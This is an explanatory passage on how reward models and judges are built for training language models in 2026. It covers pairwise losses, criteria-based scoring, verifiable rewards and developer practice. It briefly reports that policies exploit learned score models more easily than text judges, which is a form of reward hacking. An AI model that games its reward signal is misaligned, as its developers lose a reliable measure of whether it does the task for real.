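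More accurate judges don't always produce better policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on Reddit users' votes for short stories, then used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some that reasoned before answering and some that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But the verdict-only judges led to better stories in seven of eight matched settings when the judges' preferences were used to train story-writing policies.

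In one of these comparisons, the policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501, while the one trained with a verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The large judge that supplied these ratings also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared biases or errors with the verdict-only judges. The two types of judge were also trained with different algorithms, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive. The result is a good reason to test a judge by the policy it produces, but it doesn't settle which type is better.

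This experiment still used the pairwise loss, because Raychev and colleagues trained the policies with online DPO. Other methods need a number for each answer and have to calculate it from the verdicts. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a simple version in which an answer's reward is its win rate against the other answers in its group.

For coding agents, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes back to the classical Bradley-Terry fit. The method groups attempts at one task by outcome, has a judge compare attempts within each group, and fits a separate score to each attempt. For eight attempts, it schedules 20 of the 28 possible comparisons, in rounds like those of a Swiss chess tournament. Because each attempt is compared with several others, as in Zermelo's tournaments, the method no longer needs a shared function to score them. A small penalty keeps the scores finite if one attempt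 wins every comparison.

### Scoring against a list of criteria

Another approach is to write down what a good answer should contain. For *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model read each request with seven ranked answers and wrote three to five criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The criteria stayed fixed during training. In one method that *Tournament-GRPO* tests, a judge rates an answer from 0 to 10 on one criterion at a time, and the reward combines the ratings by weight. Ratings of 8, 6 and 9 with weights of 5, 3 and 2 would have a weighted average of 7.6.

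Experts can also write the criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports on training GLM 4.6, a 355-billion-parameter model, on simulated customer-support work. After one pass through the data, its success rate on new tasks of the same kind rose by 11.4 percentage points. The model also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three other benchmarks.

A list of criteria shows why an answer scored well, which a single learned reward does not. But someone has to choose the weights, and a judge's 7 on one criterion may not mean the same as its 7 on another. The same calibration problem led food researchers to use comparisons. And RankBuffer's criteria came from ranked answers, so human or machine preferences still shaped them.

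### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks don't require comparing answers, because a program can check a final number against the known solution or run code on tests. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then handles the rewards for several attempts at the same problem as it handles a judge's verdicts. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from them, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

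*GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gives an example of this. For mathematics and science, the developers chose problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. They also built more than 10,000 software-engineering environments for training the new model as an agent.

This kind of reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and it is harder to exploit than a learned one if the tests are thorough. But it can't measure which of two correct programs is easier to maintain, or whether a message of condolence is kind.

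### What developers used in 2026

The pairwise loss is still the standard way to turn comparisons into a reward model. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective and uses it to score chains of reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists reward model sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. But these models now cover a smaller part of training than they did for InstructGPT.

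GLM-5's developers used all the main types of reward in a general training stage that followed the stages for reasoning and agents: fixed rules, reward models that output a score, and judges that write text. They found that score models give steady signals and train efficiently but are easier for the policy to exploit than judges, whose verdicts vary more from one reading to the next. They don't name the loss for the score models in their description, so these may or may not use the Bradley-Terry model.

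DeepSeek went further for tasks that are hard to check, dropping separate score models and having the model being trained judge its own answers, according to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) and Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 Says About Training Platforms*. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes how the developers then merged more than ten specialist models by training a single model to match their token probabilities, which needs no reward. We can't tell how much people's comparisons contributed, because NVIDIA's summary page for the model, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, lists the collection and labelling of its training data as undisclosed.

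Other models, such as Olmo 3, are still trained with the formula through DPO. All of these models have downloadable weights, and their developers publish long technical reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't disclose how they train the reward models behind their strongest systems. Anthropic and OpenAI described their use of the pairwise loss in detail up to 2022, but outsiders can't tell from those papers whether either company still uses it.
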